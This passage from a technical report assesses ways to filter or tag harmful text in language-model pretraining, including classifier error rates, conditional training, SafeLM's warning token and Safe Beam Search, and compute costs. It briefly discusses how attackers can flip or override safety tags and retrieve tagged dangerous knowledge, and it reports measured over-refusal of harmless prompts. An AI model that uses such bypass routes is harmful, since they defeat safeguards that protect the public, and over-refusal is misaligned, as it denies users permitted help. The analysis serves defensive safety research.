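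The filter probably removed very little harmful text, so this doesn't show that filtering such text is useless. By the audit's limits, only 0.5% to 1.8% of all documents were both harmful and flagged. If the classifier also missed a third of the harmful documents, the "filtered" model still trained on many of them. A paper that used this classifier for a baseline without auditing it could easily have blamed filtering itself for the classifier's mistakes.

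### When low precision is tolerable

Minder and colleagues knew the precision was low but kept the threshold at 3. In their method, a language model reads the first part of each flagged document and writes a comment on it. A harmless document flagged by mistake stays in the corpus with a comment about harmless text. If the classifier misses a harmful document, the model being pretrained trains on it without a comment. It therefore makes sense to accept many false positives in exchange for fewer misses.

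The false positives still use compute, and how much depends on what happens to flagged documents. Writing 51.4 million comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly 22 times as much as the scoring and twice as much as training the 3-billion-parameter model. About half of the comments were for flagged documents. Given the precision measured in the audit, between 4,000 and 5,900 of those GPU-hours went to documents the classifier had flagged by mistake.

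That compute wasn't necessarily wasted, because the group also wanted comments on harmless documents and had added an equal amount of unflagged text. In small-scale tests, commenting on both flagged and unflagged documents gave better results than commenting on either kind alone. The group had planned an even split between harmful and harmless documents, but if between 10% and 38% of the flagged half was truly harmful, harmful documents made up only about 5% to 19% of those with comments. The test of "harmful only" against "benign only" therefore largely compared two sets of harmless documents, one of which contained more spam and code.

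The method tolerates these mistakes because the model that writes the comments also reads the text, so it can recognize a safety data sheet whatever score the classifier gave it. If a developer had instead attached a fixed warning label to every document that this classifier scored 5, without a second reading, more than half of the labeled documents would have been benign. A model trained on them would have learned to associate the warning with WHOIS records and source code as well as with threats.

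## Tagging text by its score instead of removing it

Conditional training tags text that scores badly instead of deleting it. Korbak and colleagues made the modern case for this in 2023. Later versions differ mostly in where the tags come from, how much of the corpus is tagged, and how the developer uses the tags after training.

Write xᵢ for the i-th of a document's n sentences or lines, and cᵢ for its "good" or "bad" marker. Training pushes up the probability of the markers and the text together:

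contribution of document x = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This is ordinary next-token prediction on slightly longer text, so the training objective itself doesn't have to change.

Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The first task was to avoid toxic language, as scored by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. The second was to avoid personal details such as phone numbers, which the scorer found with pattern-matching rules and a small program that recognizes names. The third was to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide, which a rule-based checker can test line by line.

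They then scored 4,096 samples from each trained model. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal details and code style, it also reduced general ability more than any other method they tried, judging by how much the model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3. Conditional training matched ordinary training on most ability tests, but not on a set of programming problems.

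Adding the tags later in training worked less well. On personal details, where a lower score is better, a model trained with tags from the beginning scored 0.0013. Models that started with ordinary training scored 0.0018 when the tags covered the last half of the tokens, and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth.

These results favor tagging because Detoxify both assigned the tags and scored the output. Using the same scorer for both hides its mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect. If Detoxify wrongly rates a harmless word as toxic, a model that avoids the word gets a better score.

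### What the tags add to the bill

Korbak and colleagues' toxicity tags added a third to the training compute because the scorer was as large as the model. The rule-based code checker needs almost no compute by comparison. They argue that the overhead is low in practice because the scorer can be much smaller than the model and developers can compress it further, which is true of a frontier model.

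Tags also add tokens that the model has to process. If sentences average 25 tokens, a one-token marker before each sentence makes the text 4% longer and adds about as much to training compute. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, scoring the text with Detoxify would add only 0.08%, so the markers would take nearly 50 times as much compute as the scoring. One marker per 1,000-token document would add just 0.1%.

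The classifier reads the same number of tokens whether it scores sentences or documents, so scoring costs about the same. With the extra 4%, sentence tags show more precisely where the problem is. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of each other, about a third of harmless documents with 40 sentences contain at least one wrong tag. A document tag based on the any-chunk rule would mark all of such a document "bad", while sentence tags would mislabel only the wrongly flagged sentences.

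Scoring sentences separately can also cause errors, because whether a sentence is harmful can depend on the surrounding text. A classifier that scores a threat from a novel on its own can't distinguish it from any other threat. Sentence-level tags still worked better than document-level ones. One likely reason is that a tag at the top of a long document becomes redundant after a few paragraphs, once the model can infer the same information from the text.

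### What a wrong tag does

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment as Bayesian inference, and this makes the effect of errors easier to follow. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a text x after the "good" marker:

p(x | good) = p(good | x) × p(x) ÷ p(good)

With a fixed threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails. So if each document has a single tag and the model learns perfectly, sampling after the "good" tag gives the same distribution of text as sampling from a model trained on filtered data. The difference is that the tagged model has also learned from the text that failed.

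A false negative therefore does much the same harm to the output with tagging as with removal. In the first section's example, the classifier caught 950 of 1,000 target documents in a corpus of a million. With tagging, the 50 it missed carry the "good" marker and make up about one in 20,000 of the documents that do, so the target's share of the text the model imitates has fallen by a factor of 20. The misses are also systematic. If the scorer catches crude abuse but misses polite abuse, the model learns that polite abuse is good.

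Tagging has an advantage over removal when a filter flags text by mistake. The three toxicity filters that Welbl and colleagues tried on C4 removed 15%, 43% and 78% of the documents. Tagging would have kept those documents, including the facts, vocabulary and grammar in them.

But tagging a text can still make the model less likely to produce text like it. C4's word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English, against 7.6% of all pages. If Google had used the list to tag pages instead, a model that learned the tagged corpus perfectly would, when prompted with the "good" tag, write in that dialect 37% less often than one trained on the untagged corpus. Filtering causes the same distortion, though the tagged model would probably handle input in the dialect better than a model trained on the filtered corpus.

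How much low precision matters depends on how the developer uses the tags. In the example, most of the text tagged "bad" is harmless, so the tag means very little. This is a smaller problem if the developer only ever samples after the "good" tag, because only 1% of the harmless text was wrongly tagged "bad". It is a much larger problem if the developer relies on the "bad" tag as a warning, as in later systems.

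A style checker can be right or wrong about a line of Python, but for some targets, such as human preferences, it isn't clear what counts as an error. In earlier projects cited by Korbak, paid annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and with researchers 63% and 77% of the time. A scorer trained on such judgments can't be much more consistent than the people who made them.

### A warning tag and a decoder that avoids it

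Maini and colleagues marked only the unsafe text when they prepared data for their SafeLM models. They inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each flagged passage, at a rate of 5% of its length. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

Because the tag can turn up anywhere in unsafe text, the model has to estimate at every position whether a tag is coming. That estimate works as a built-in harm detector, and the team's Safe Beam Search uses it while the model writes. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations, called beams, instead of committing to one. The safe version repeats four steps:

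1. Extend each beam with its most likely next tokens, one candidate for each.
2. For every candidate, compute the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probability.
4. Of those left, keep the ones that the model finds most likely as text.

A lookahead search with ten beams and ten possible next tokens for each has to evaluate 100 candidates per token of output, where ordinary sampling evaluates one. The developer scores the corpus only once but has to run this search for every answer.

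The main test was again the attack success rate after fine-tuning on grade-school math:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, tags only in fine-tuning | About 30% |
| Rewritten text, refusals and moral education, no tags | 20.0% |
| The same data with tags, and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues compare the second row with the last and conclude that tags have to be present from pretraining. The comparison seems to overstate the tags' effect, because the model in the last row also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those alone bring the rate down to 20.0%. The tags and the decoder together account for the remaining drop of about 12 points, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

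The scorer's false positives pass straight into this detector. If the model has learned the pattern well, then before any tag has appeared in the text,

probability of the tag at the next position ≈ 5% × probability that the scorer would flag this text

The second factor reflects whether text would be flagged rather than whether it is harmful. The EPFL audit found that the team's released classifier gives its top score to many WHOIS records and chemical safety sheets. A model trained on such tags would give a warning tag about as high a probability in a safety sheet as in a death threat, and Safe Beam Search would steer away from both.

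Nobody has measured that effect directly. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on a sample of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. Minder and colleagues later found that Maini and colleagues' model, SafeLM, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models. When they post-trained SafeLM's base model themselves, the rate fell to 17.3%, so most of the excess came from Maini and colleagues' post-training rather than the pretraining data.

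Sam and colleagues varied when the rewritten text, refusals and tags first appeared in training. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those that switched to this data partway through. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the first token worked best, whether the models were tested after pretraining, instruction tuning or math fine-tuning. This is probably because Safe Beam Search depends on the tag, so it works better when the model has trained with the tag for as long as possible. Linear classifiers also separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when they used activations from models that had seen tags from the beginning.

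An exception was attacks that search for a string of characters to break the model, against which Safe Beam Search worked better in models that had started at 20% or 60%. Starting at the first token also made the decoder refuse harmless requests slightly more often, though its answers to the rest were more helpful.

The same study suggests that training only on safe data may reduce a model's trivia knowledge. On a trivia test, the model trained on the full mixture from the start got 12.7% of the questions right, and the model trained only on safe data got 6.0%. Their averages over seven ability tests barely differed, at 37.2% and 36.1%. Starting earlier also increases the total amount of synthetic text, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of timing.

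### Comments that give a reason

A tag marks a passage as flawed without explaining why. Minder and colleagues inserted first-person comments that can give a reason, because they relate the passage to a written set of principles. The comments average 53 tokens, and each follows a marker for the assistant. The model trains on both the documents and the comments. The comments appear in about a tenth of the documents and lengthen the corpus by only 0.55%, much less than a marker before every sentence would.

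Each comment sits at a random point in its document and is based only on the text before it. If the harmful passage comes later, the comment can't cover it, even though the classifier flagged the document correctly.

The team compared comments spread through all of pretraining with the same comments saved for its final stage. Starting early made the models choose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas, by about 4 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 points for the 3-billion one, which also trained on five times as much text. But comments in the final stage alone were enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

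At the smaller scale, third-person comments and plain summaries did little to improve the model's grasp of the principles. Comments on harmful documents also did little when the model no longer trained on the documents' own text. This last result fits the argument for tagging, since it suggests that the model needs to learn the bad text to benefit from the comment about it. However, these results come from single runs of a small model.

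The protection was also less durable than the SafeLM results suggest. After more training on chemistry lessons, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and pretraining with comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 lessons brought the rate back to about 2%.

### Tags that need no classifier

Labels can also come from a text's source. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early example, the model CTRL, whose developers gave each source corpus its own marker and used the markers to choose a style of output.

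In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) started each page with its web address, shortened to the site's name. Common Crawl already records the address, so this method needs no scoring. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

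A model trained only on tagged text does badly without tags. When Gao and colleagues tagged every page with its address and then ran the model on plain prompts, its average fell to 50.3%. They fixed this by leaving the addresses out for the last 10% of training, which gave the 56.7%. Mixing the same share of untagged pages throughout training gave 56.4%, so the order matters less than having some untagged text. They ran each experiment once, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

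Adding an address to the prompt still steers the model's output after the untagged phase. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than using no address. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses also helped if they sounded like quiz sites.

A page's address is a fact about the page, so it can't be a false positive. But it doesn't show whether the text is harmful, since plenty of harmless text comes from disreputable sites. In one variation, the team replaced every address with a random string, and the benchmark average didn't change. So for general ability, the model seems to need only labels that group pages consistently, whatever the labels mean. A scorer that makes the same mistake every time might therefore do little damage to ability,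 although it would still spoil the tag as a way to control harm.

When the team instead had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each page, the average was 56.6%, about the same as with the labels that took no extra compute. Writing the topics took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, about as much as pretraining the model being tested.

### Tags from large judges

Two projects from 2026 use large scorers, despite the extra compute, to get more informative tags. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a judge with about 3 billion active parameters to grade documents for writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They turned the grades into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and placed it at the top of the document, aiming to improve the trained model's ability rather than its safety.

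In one experiment, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, with only selected math and code tagged, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In other tests, tagged training reached the same performance as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used to grade the text. Without a label in the prompt, the tagged model did about as well as the ordinary one, so the labels seem to have changed what the model produces when given a label more than what it knows. The main comparisons are with ordinary training, so they don't show whether filtering by the same grades would have worked as well.

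Developers may not need to tag all their data. In a test that continued training a partly trained model, the average score was 53.1 with 15% of the data tagged, 53.2 with all of it tagged, and 46.8 with ordinary training. The two tagged models differed more on individual tests. One scored 27 points higher on one math test, and the other scored 12 points higher on another. Cui and colleagues think the grades are noisier on Common Crawl text, so tagging it adds little. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar result for toxicity in PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, which had control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

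In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the single label with a vocabulary of 844 features. They ran each 128-token segment through Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and a sparse autoencoder, and recorded which features were active. This took 5% to 10% of the compute budget for their 3-billion-parameter model. The share is that low only because the model trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They estimate it would be around 50% for a corpus without repeats.

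The cost rule gives similar figures. For each scorer in this section that is a neural network, the table assumes that it reads the whole corpus once:

| Scorer | Beside the model its developers trained | Beside a model with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (124 million parameters) | 33% | 0.08% |
| Cui and colleagues' judge (3 billion active) | 13% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 for Castillo and colleagues (4 billion) | 44% | 2.7% |
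| Topic writer for Gao and colleagues (8 billion) | 167% | 5.4% |

Tagging 15% of the data would reduce the second row to 2% and 0.3%. The figures exclude the judge's instructions and anything it writes, an omission that matters most for judges that produce a critique. Cui and colleagues also replaced the label with a one- or two-sentence critique, and the average rose from 53.1 to 55.7.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) presents an alternative to tagging in which the model being trained writes its own continuation of a passage and a teacher model judges it. The model doesn't have to imitate the original continuation when it is unsafe or false. Generating new continuations adds computation to each training step, whereas reusing a tag requires none.

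### What tagged text still teaches

A model trained on tagged text still learns the bad text, because training raises the probability of a passage marked "bad" just as it does for any other passage. If the passage explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the explanation ends up in the model's weights, and anyone who can put "bad" in front of a prompt can ask for it, which includes everyone when the weights are public.

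Attackers may not need the marker to provoke bad output. Korbak and colleagues spent ten rounds having a language model write prompts designed to provoke it. The conditionally trained models resisted much better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal details, but their scores kept getting worse, with no sign of leveling off.

Castillo and colleagues explain why a tag inside the text is fragile. Let f be the kind of text that the model believes it is reading. Its prediction is then an average over the possibilities:

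p(next token | text so far) = sum over f of p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

Whoever writes the prompt controls the text so far, and therefore the last factor. A "good" marker at the beginning is only one piece of evidence, and a page of abuse after it is evidence to the contrary.

Their solution is to feed the features in through a separate part of the network, which the text can't change. They also spliced documents together during training, so that the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the features. When an attacker added text to the prompt to cancel a requested concept, their model kept about 90% of its original score for expressing it. Two stronger open models that got the request in their prompts kept 26% and 19%. However, the tests used general concepts rather than harmful ones, and attacks on the network's internals still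 removed most of the control. A more robust switch is also only harder for an outsider to flip, and the model keeps all its knowledge.

The reply to the objection is that tagging is meant to change behavior. Korbak and colleagues want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it, which is reasonable for toxicity. Knowing what an insult looks like isn't dangerous, and a model needs that knowledge to moderate a forum. Knowing the history of a massacre isn't dangerous either, and Maini and colleagues wanted their model to understand it.

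Tagging fails when the content itself is dangerous. A correct protocol for culturing a virus is just as useful to an attacker with a tag in front of it, so removing such text, as *Deep Ignorance* does, is better. Tagging could even make matters worse by giving the most dangerous passages a shared label that can be used to retrieve them.

A developer can use both methods, deleting the few documents that teach a dangerous technique and tagging the many that are merely unpleasant. Tagging the weapons filter's doubtful cases instead of deleting them would keep the harmless ones in the corpus, but it would also keep the dangerous ones, because its scores don't separate the two.

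## A worked estimate for a corpus of 20 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens of text and plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters once on all of it. The corpus holds about 20 billion documents if they average about 1,000 tokens each, as in Essential-Web. Training takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs by the 6ND rule.

Converting FLOPs into GPU-hours requires an assumed speed. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on pretraining with synthetic text, gives an H100's peak as 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but real jobs run well below that. This estimate uses 400 trillion for training, close to what Minder and colleagues achieved, and 200 trillion for scoring. At the assumed training speed, training takes 8.3 million GPU-hours.

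H100 rental prices vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price at $2.95 an hour on November 28. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gave median list prices in November of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. For a large customer, $3 an hour is reasonable, and at that price the training run costs $25 million.

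Older dollar estimates can be badly out of date. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 two years later. A low price also doesn't guarantee supply. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

### Five ways to score the corpus

String matching and linear n-gram models run on ordinary processors. The cloud company Nebius has charged hourly rates of $0.015 per virtual processor and $0.0045 per gigabyte of memory since October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (2026). A physical core usually counts as two virtual processors, so a core with 4 gigabytes of memory costs about 5 cents an hour.

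The table assumes that a core can check 10 million characters a second against a word list and that a token averages four characters. For the n-gram model, it uses the earlier figure of a million tokens a second.

| Option | FLOPs | Machine time | Cost | Share of training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Almost none | 2,200 core-hours | $110 | About 0% |
| Linear n-gram model | 4 × 10^15 | 5,600 core-hours | $280 | About 0% |
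| 400-million-parameter encoder on everything | 1.6 × 10^22 | 22,000 GPU-hours | $67,000 | 0.13% |
| 7-billion-parameter model on everything | 2.8 × 10^23 | 389,000 GPU-hours | $1.2 million | 2.3% |
| Blocklist, then the 7-billion-parameter model on 8% of the text | 2.2 × 10^22 | 31,000 GPU-hours | $93,000 | 0.19% |

The arithmetic for the encoder is

2 × (4 × 10^8 parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs

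1.6 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^14 a second) = 8 × 10^7 seconds = 22,200 GPU-hours

22,200 × $3 = $67,000

and for the blocklist with the larger model it is

0.08 × 2 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.24 × 10^22 FLOPs

2.24 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^14 a second) = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds = 31,100 GPU-hours

31,100 × $3 = $93,000

The cost in the last row is probably too low, because it assumes that 8% of the documents contain 8% of the text. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues escalated were about twice as long as average. If that holds here, the pipeline costs $187,000, nearly three times as much as running the encoder on everything.

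The encoder also scores the documents with no listed keyword, which the pipeline never checks. A developer with $25 million to spend on training therefore has little reason to put a blocklist in front of a small classifier. The blocklist is useful only if the second stage is a much larger model that is clearly more accurate on real documents.

### What happens when the GPUs sit idle

Speed affects these costs more than any other assumption. In O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run, each GPU averaged about 7 trillion operations a second, under 1% of the peak. At that rate, the encoder would need about 630,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.9 million, more than the 7-billion-parameter model in the table. Its share of training FLOPs would still be 0.13%, but its share of GPU-hours would rise to 7.6%.

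The largest comparable job falls between these extremes. *Essential-Web v1.0* labeled 24 trillion tokens with its half-billion-parameter model in about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X. That scales to 75,000 GPU-hours for 20 trillion tokens, over three times the table's figure for the encoder. The model wrote about 51 tokens of labels per document, and a version that output scores directly ran 2.7 times as fast in the paper's tests. Dividing 75,000 by 2.7 and adjusting for the slightly smaller encoder gives about 22,000 GPU-hours, which matches the table. The match is partly luck, since the MI300X and H100 are different chips, but it suggests that 200 trillion operations a second is a realistic target.

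A model's speed can depend more on the length of its answers than on its size. In Essential-Web, a small model writing answers that averaged 791 tokens was only 3.6 times as fast as a model 64 times larger. Shortening the answers to 51 tokens made the small model ten times faster. The table assumes that the 7-billion-parameter model gives only a score. If writing out its reasons slowed it tenfold, scoring the corpus with it would cost about $12 million, nearly half as much as the training run.

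Scoring can run on spot GPUs, which cloud companies sell at a discount but can take back at short notice. Sarı found a median discount of 46% for the group of GPUs that includes the H100. A scoring job that loses a machine has to redo only the files that machine was working on.

### Costs outside the table

A developer also has to pay to build the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs to produce their labels and rewritten papers. At the assumed scoring speed, that is roughly 250 GPU-hours, which costs under $1,000. But WMDP's expert-made materials cost over $200,000, three times as much as running the encoder over the whole corpus.

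Essential-Web used far more labels. A 32-billion-parameter model labeled 104.6 million documents, which would take at least 21,000 GPU-hours at the measured speed. This was probably more than necessary, because training on 12 billion tokens of labeled text instead of 82 billion later gave similar agreement with the reference labels. The smaller set would be about 12 million documents and take about 2,300 GPU-hours to label.

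Failed attempts also use compute. In *It's All Training*, producing the final synthetic corpus took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours, and the rest went to development. A scoring project could split its compute similarly, especially if the developer trains small models to compare filters, as Penedo and colleagues did.

Reading and storing the text costs little. Minder and colleagues stored 876 billion tokens in 1.6 terabytes, so 20 trillion would fill about 37 terabytes in the same format. The raw text takes up about 80 terabytes, which costs $1,600 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. At the assumed speed, each GPU running the encoder processes 250,000 tokens a second, or about a megabyte of text. The developer still needs enough CPUs to decompress and tokenize the text fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

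Other languages need their own labels and tests. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained for Romanian web pages. The researchers compared three models, one trained on the classifier's selection, one on unfiltered text and one on another filter's selection. Training them took 1,848 GPU-hours in total. Repeating that for 12 languages would take as many GPU-hours as running the encoder on all 20 trillion tokens, even with only one run per dataset, which was all the Romanian team had the resources for.

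Code needs separate tests too, since classifiers trained mostly on web pages can wrongly flag it. A developer could exclude code from filtering, but the filter would then miss exploit code and any dangerous text in comments.

### A new threshold or a new definition

The developer should save each document's score, not just the decision to keep or remove it. At 4 bytes each, scores for 20 billion documents fill 80 gigabytes, a thousandth of the space that the raw text takes. The developer can then change the threshold by rereading that file and making a new list of documents, which needs no GPUs and costs almost nothing.

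Long documents are an exception if the developer saves only one score for each. With only the highest chunk score, the developer can't test a rule that averages the chunks. Saving every chunk's score avoids this and takes little more space. In a multi-stage pipeline, the developer can apply a new threshold without running the classifier again, but only to documents that reached it the first time. Documents that the blocklist let through have no score, so loosening the keyword rule means running the classifier on the documents it newly escalates.

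Lowering the threshold takes no extra compute, but it can also make a classifier useless. Essential-Web tested a simple fastText classifier on pages from known math websites. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 74.6% of those pages and selected 3.8% of a web sample. At 0.1, it found 98.5% but selected 47.9% of the sample, so removing math at that setting would discard almost half the web.

Changing the definition of harm is more expensive, especially if the developer broadens it. Biology scores don't show which documents are about chemistry, whatever the threshold, so to filter for chemical weapons as well, the developer has to make new labels, train a new classifier and run it over all 20 trillion tokens. That costs another $67,000 for the encoder alone. Narrowing the definition is much cheaper. To stop removing ordinary news about COVID, for example, the developer only needs to rescore the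 documents already flagged. If those documents total a trillion tokens, rescoring them takes about 1,100 GPU-hours and costs $3,300.

Stored labels like Essential-Web's can make some new passes unnecessary. A filter for its mathematics label found 98.0% of the pages from known math sites while selecting only 0.5% of the sample. Reusing labels works only if they are detailed enough. For example, a subject label can't separate a vaccine study from instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

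Another option is to save the encoder's embedding of each document. At 1,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, embeddings for the whole corpus take 40 terabytes and cost about $9,600 a year to store. A linear classifier on top of them can apply a new definition with almost no compute. Storage is cheaper than rescoring if the definition changes more than once every seven years, which seems very likely. But an embedding trained for other purposes may not capture two dangerous sentences in a long article.

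The developer can use the same scores for several models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this point about its own annotations, which took about three days on eight H100s, regardless of the size of the model being trained. But new scores can't remove text from a model that has already learned it. If the definition changes after training, applying it fully means training again for $25 million, which is far more than the $67,000 for scoring.

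### How many tokens the errors affect

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the corpus contains 20 billion target tokens and 19.98 trillion harmless ones. The false-positive rates below, 2% and 5%, are roughly the shares of annealing documents that O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline removed at its two thresholds. We can use these shares as false-positive rates because, with such a rare target, nearly all the removed text would be harmless. Both rates are probably too high for ordinary web text. The recall figures are assumptions.

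| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 5% |
| Target tokens removed | 16 billion | 19 billion |
| Target tokens missed | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| Harmless tokens wrongly removed | 400 billion | 1 trillion |
| Precision | 3.8% | 1.9% |

Lowering the threshold removes another 3% of the corpus, at a ratio of 200 harmless tokens to every target token. The model would then train on only a quarter as much target text, so a developer who has other text available should probably use the lower threshold.

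If microbiology and related subjects make up 1% of the corpus, a filter could wrongly delete all of that text and still have an overall false-positive rate of only about 1%. The developer therefore needs to measure false positives by subject as well as overall.

With 95% recall, the model still trains on a billion target tokens, over three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in. The two amounts aren't equivalent, because their attack used concentrated research papers, whereas missed text is scattered and probably less informative. Even so, 95% recall may not be enough to keep a large model from learning the material.

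The developer could have the 7-billion-parameter model check the trillion flagged tokens for about $60,000. If the model correctly classified nine tenths of the harmless text, it would return 900 billion tokens to the corpus. It would also return every dangerous document that it misclassified as harmless, which is probably how the second stage undid Anthropic's filter. The developer should therefore test the model on real flagged documents first.

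### Finding the documents that the filter missed

At the lower threshold, the filter leaves about 19 billion documents unflagged. To estimate how many belong to the target, the developer can review a random sample. If a share p of the unflagged documents are misses, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a filter's miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in a random sample of n documents is about e^(-np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A sample with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 documents with no misses.

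A miss rate below 1 in 10,000 among unflagged documents would be useful at this corpus's prevalence. One in 10,000 of the unflagged documents is 1.9 million, and the filter caught about 19 million, so recall would be at least 91%. The same bound could be useless for a rarer target. If only one document in 20,000 belonged to the target, even a filter that flagged nothing would meet it.

A good filter would also usually fail this test. With the assumed recall of 95%, about one in 19,000 unflagged documents is a miss, so a sample of 30,000 would contain 1.6 misses on average and none only about a fifth of the time. After finding one miss, the developer would need to check about 47,000 documents in total to establish the same bound.

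The cost depends on whether people or a language model label the documents. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid $416 for people to label 5,000 TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labeled about 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made 143,933 grammatical classifications for about $104, a similar price per label.

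Web documents are much longer than comments. A person reading 250 words a minute needs three minutes for 750 words, which costs about 80 cents at the first study's pay rate, including the platform's fee. Reviewing 30,000 documents would take 1,500 hours and cost $24,000. Experts at $100 an hour would cost $150,000, more than twice as much as scoring the entire corpus with the encoder. At the GPT-5 prices in the grammar study, a model could review a document for about half a cent, assuming 2,000 tokens of instructions and text and a 200-token answer. The whole sample would cost about $135.

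Sampling by score can reduce how many documents need review, because misses tend to score just under the threshold, as they did for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If all the misses are in the top tenth of the unflagged documents by score, a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in that tenth means a rate below 1 in 10,000 overall. Showing this takes a sample of 3,000 documents with no misses, instead of 30,000.

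The method is even more useful for estimating the number of misses, and Reflection used it for this on scanned pages. Suppose the unflagged documents include a million misses, and 90% of them are in the top 1% of those documents by score. About one in 210 documents in that top 1% is a miss, so a random sample of 3,000 from it would contain about 14 misses. Finding that many by sampling randomly from all the unflagged documents would take about 270,000 documents.

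These savings depend on the classifier giving its misses fairly high scores. Sampling near the threshold never finds a miss with a score near zero, so without an assumption about such documents, the developer must still sample about 30,000 documents with lower scores to guarantee the bound.

To help find these documents, the developer could have a different model review 300,000 random unflagged documents for about $1,350 and ask people to read only the ones it flags. If the model wrongly flagged 1%, people would read about 3,000 documents for $2,400. With a recall of 90%, it would find about 14 of the 16 misses expected in the sample. This would cost less than a sixth as much as having people read 30,000 random documents and would find far more of the misses, including ones with low scores.

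The reviewing model will also miss some documents, so people should read a sample of what it cleared. The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognize every target document. If they recognize only 80%, the sample has to grow from 30,000 to 37,500. If they consistently overlook the same kind of document as the filter, a larger sample won't reveal those documents.
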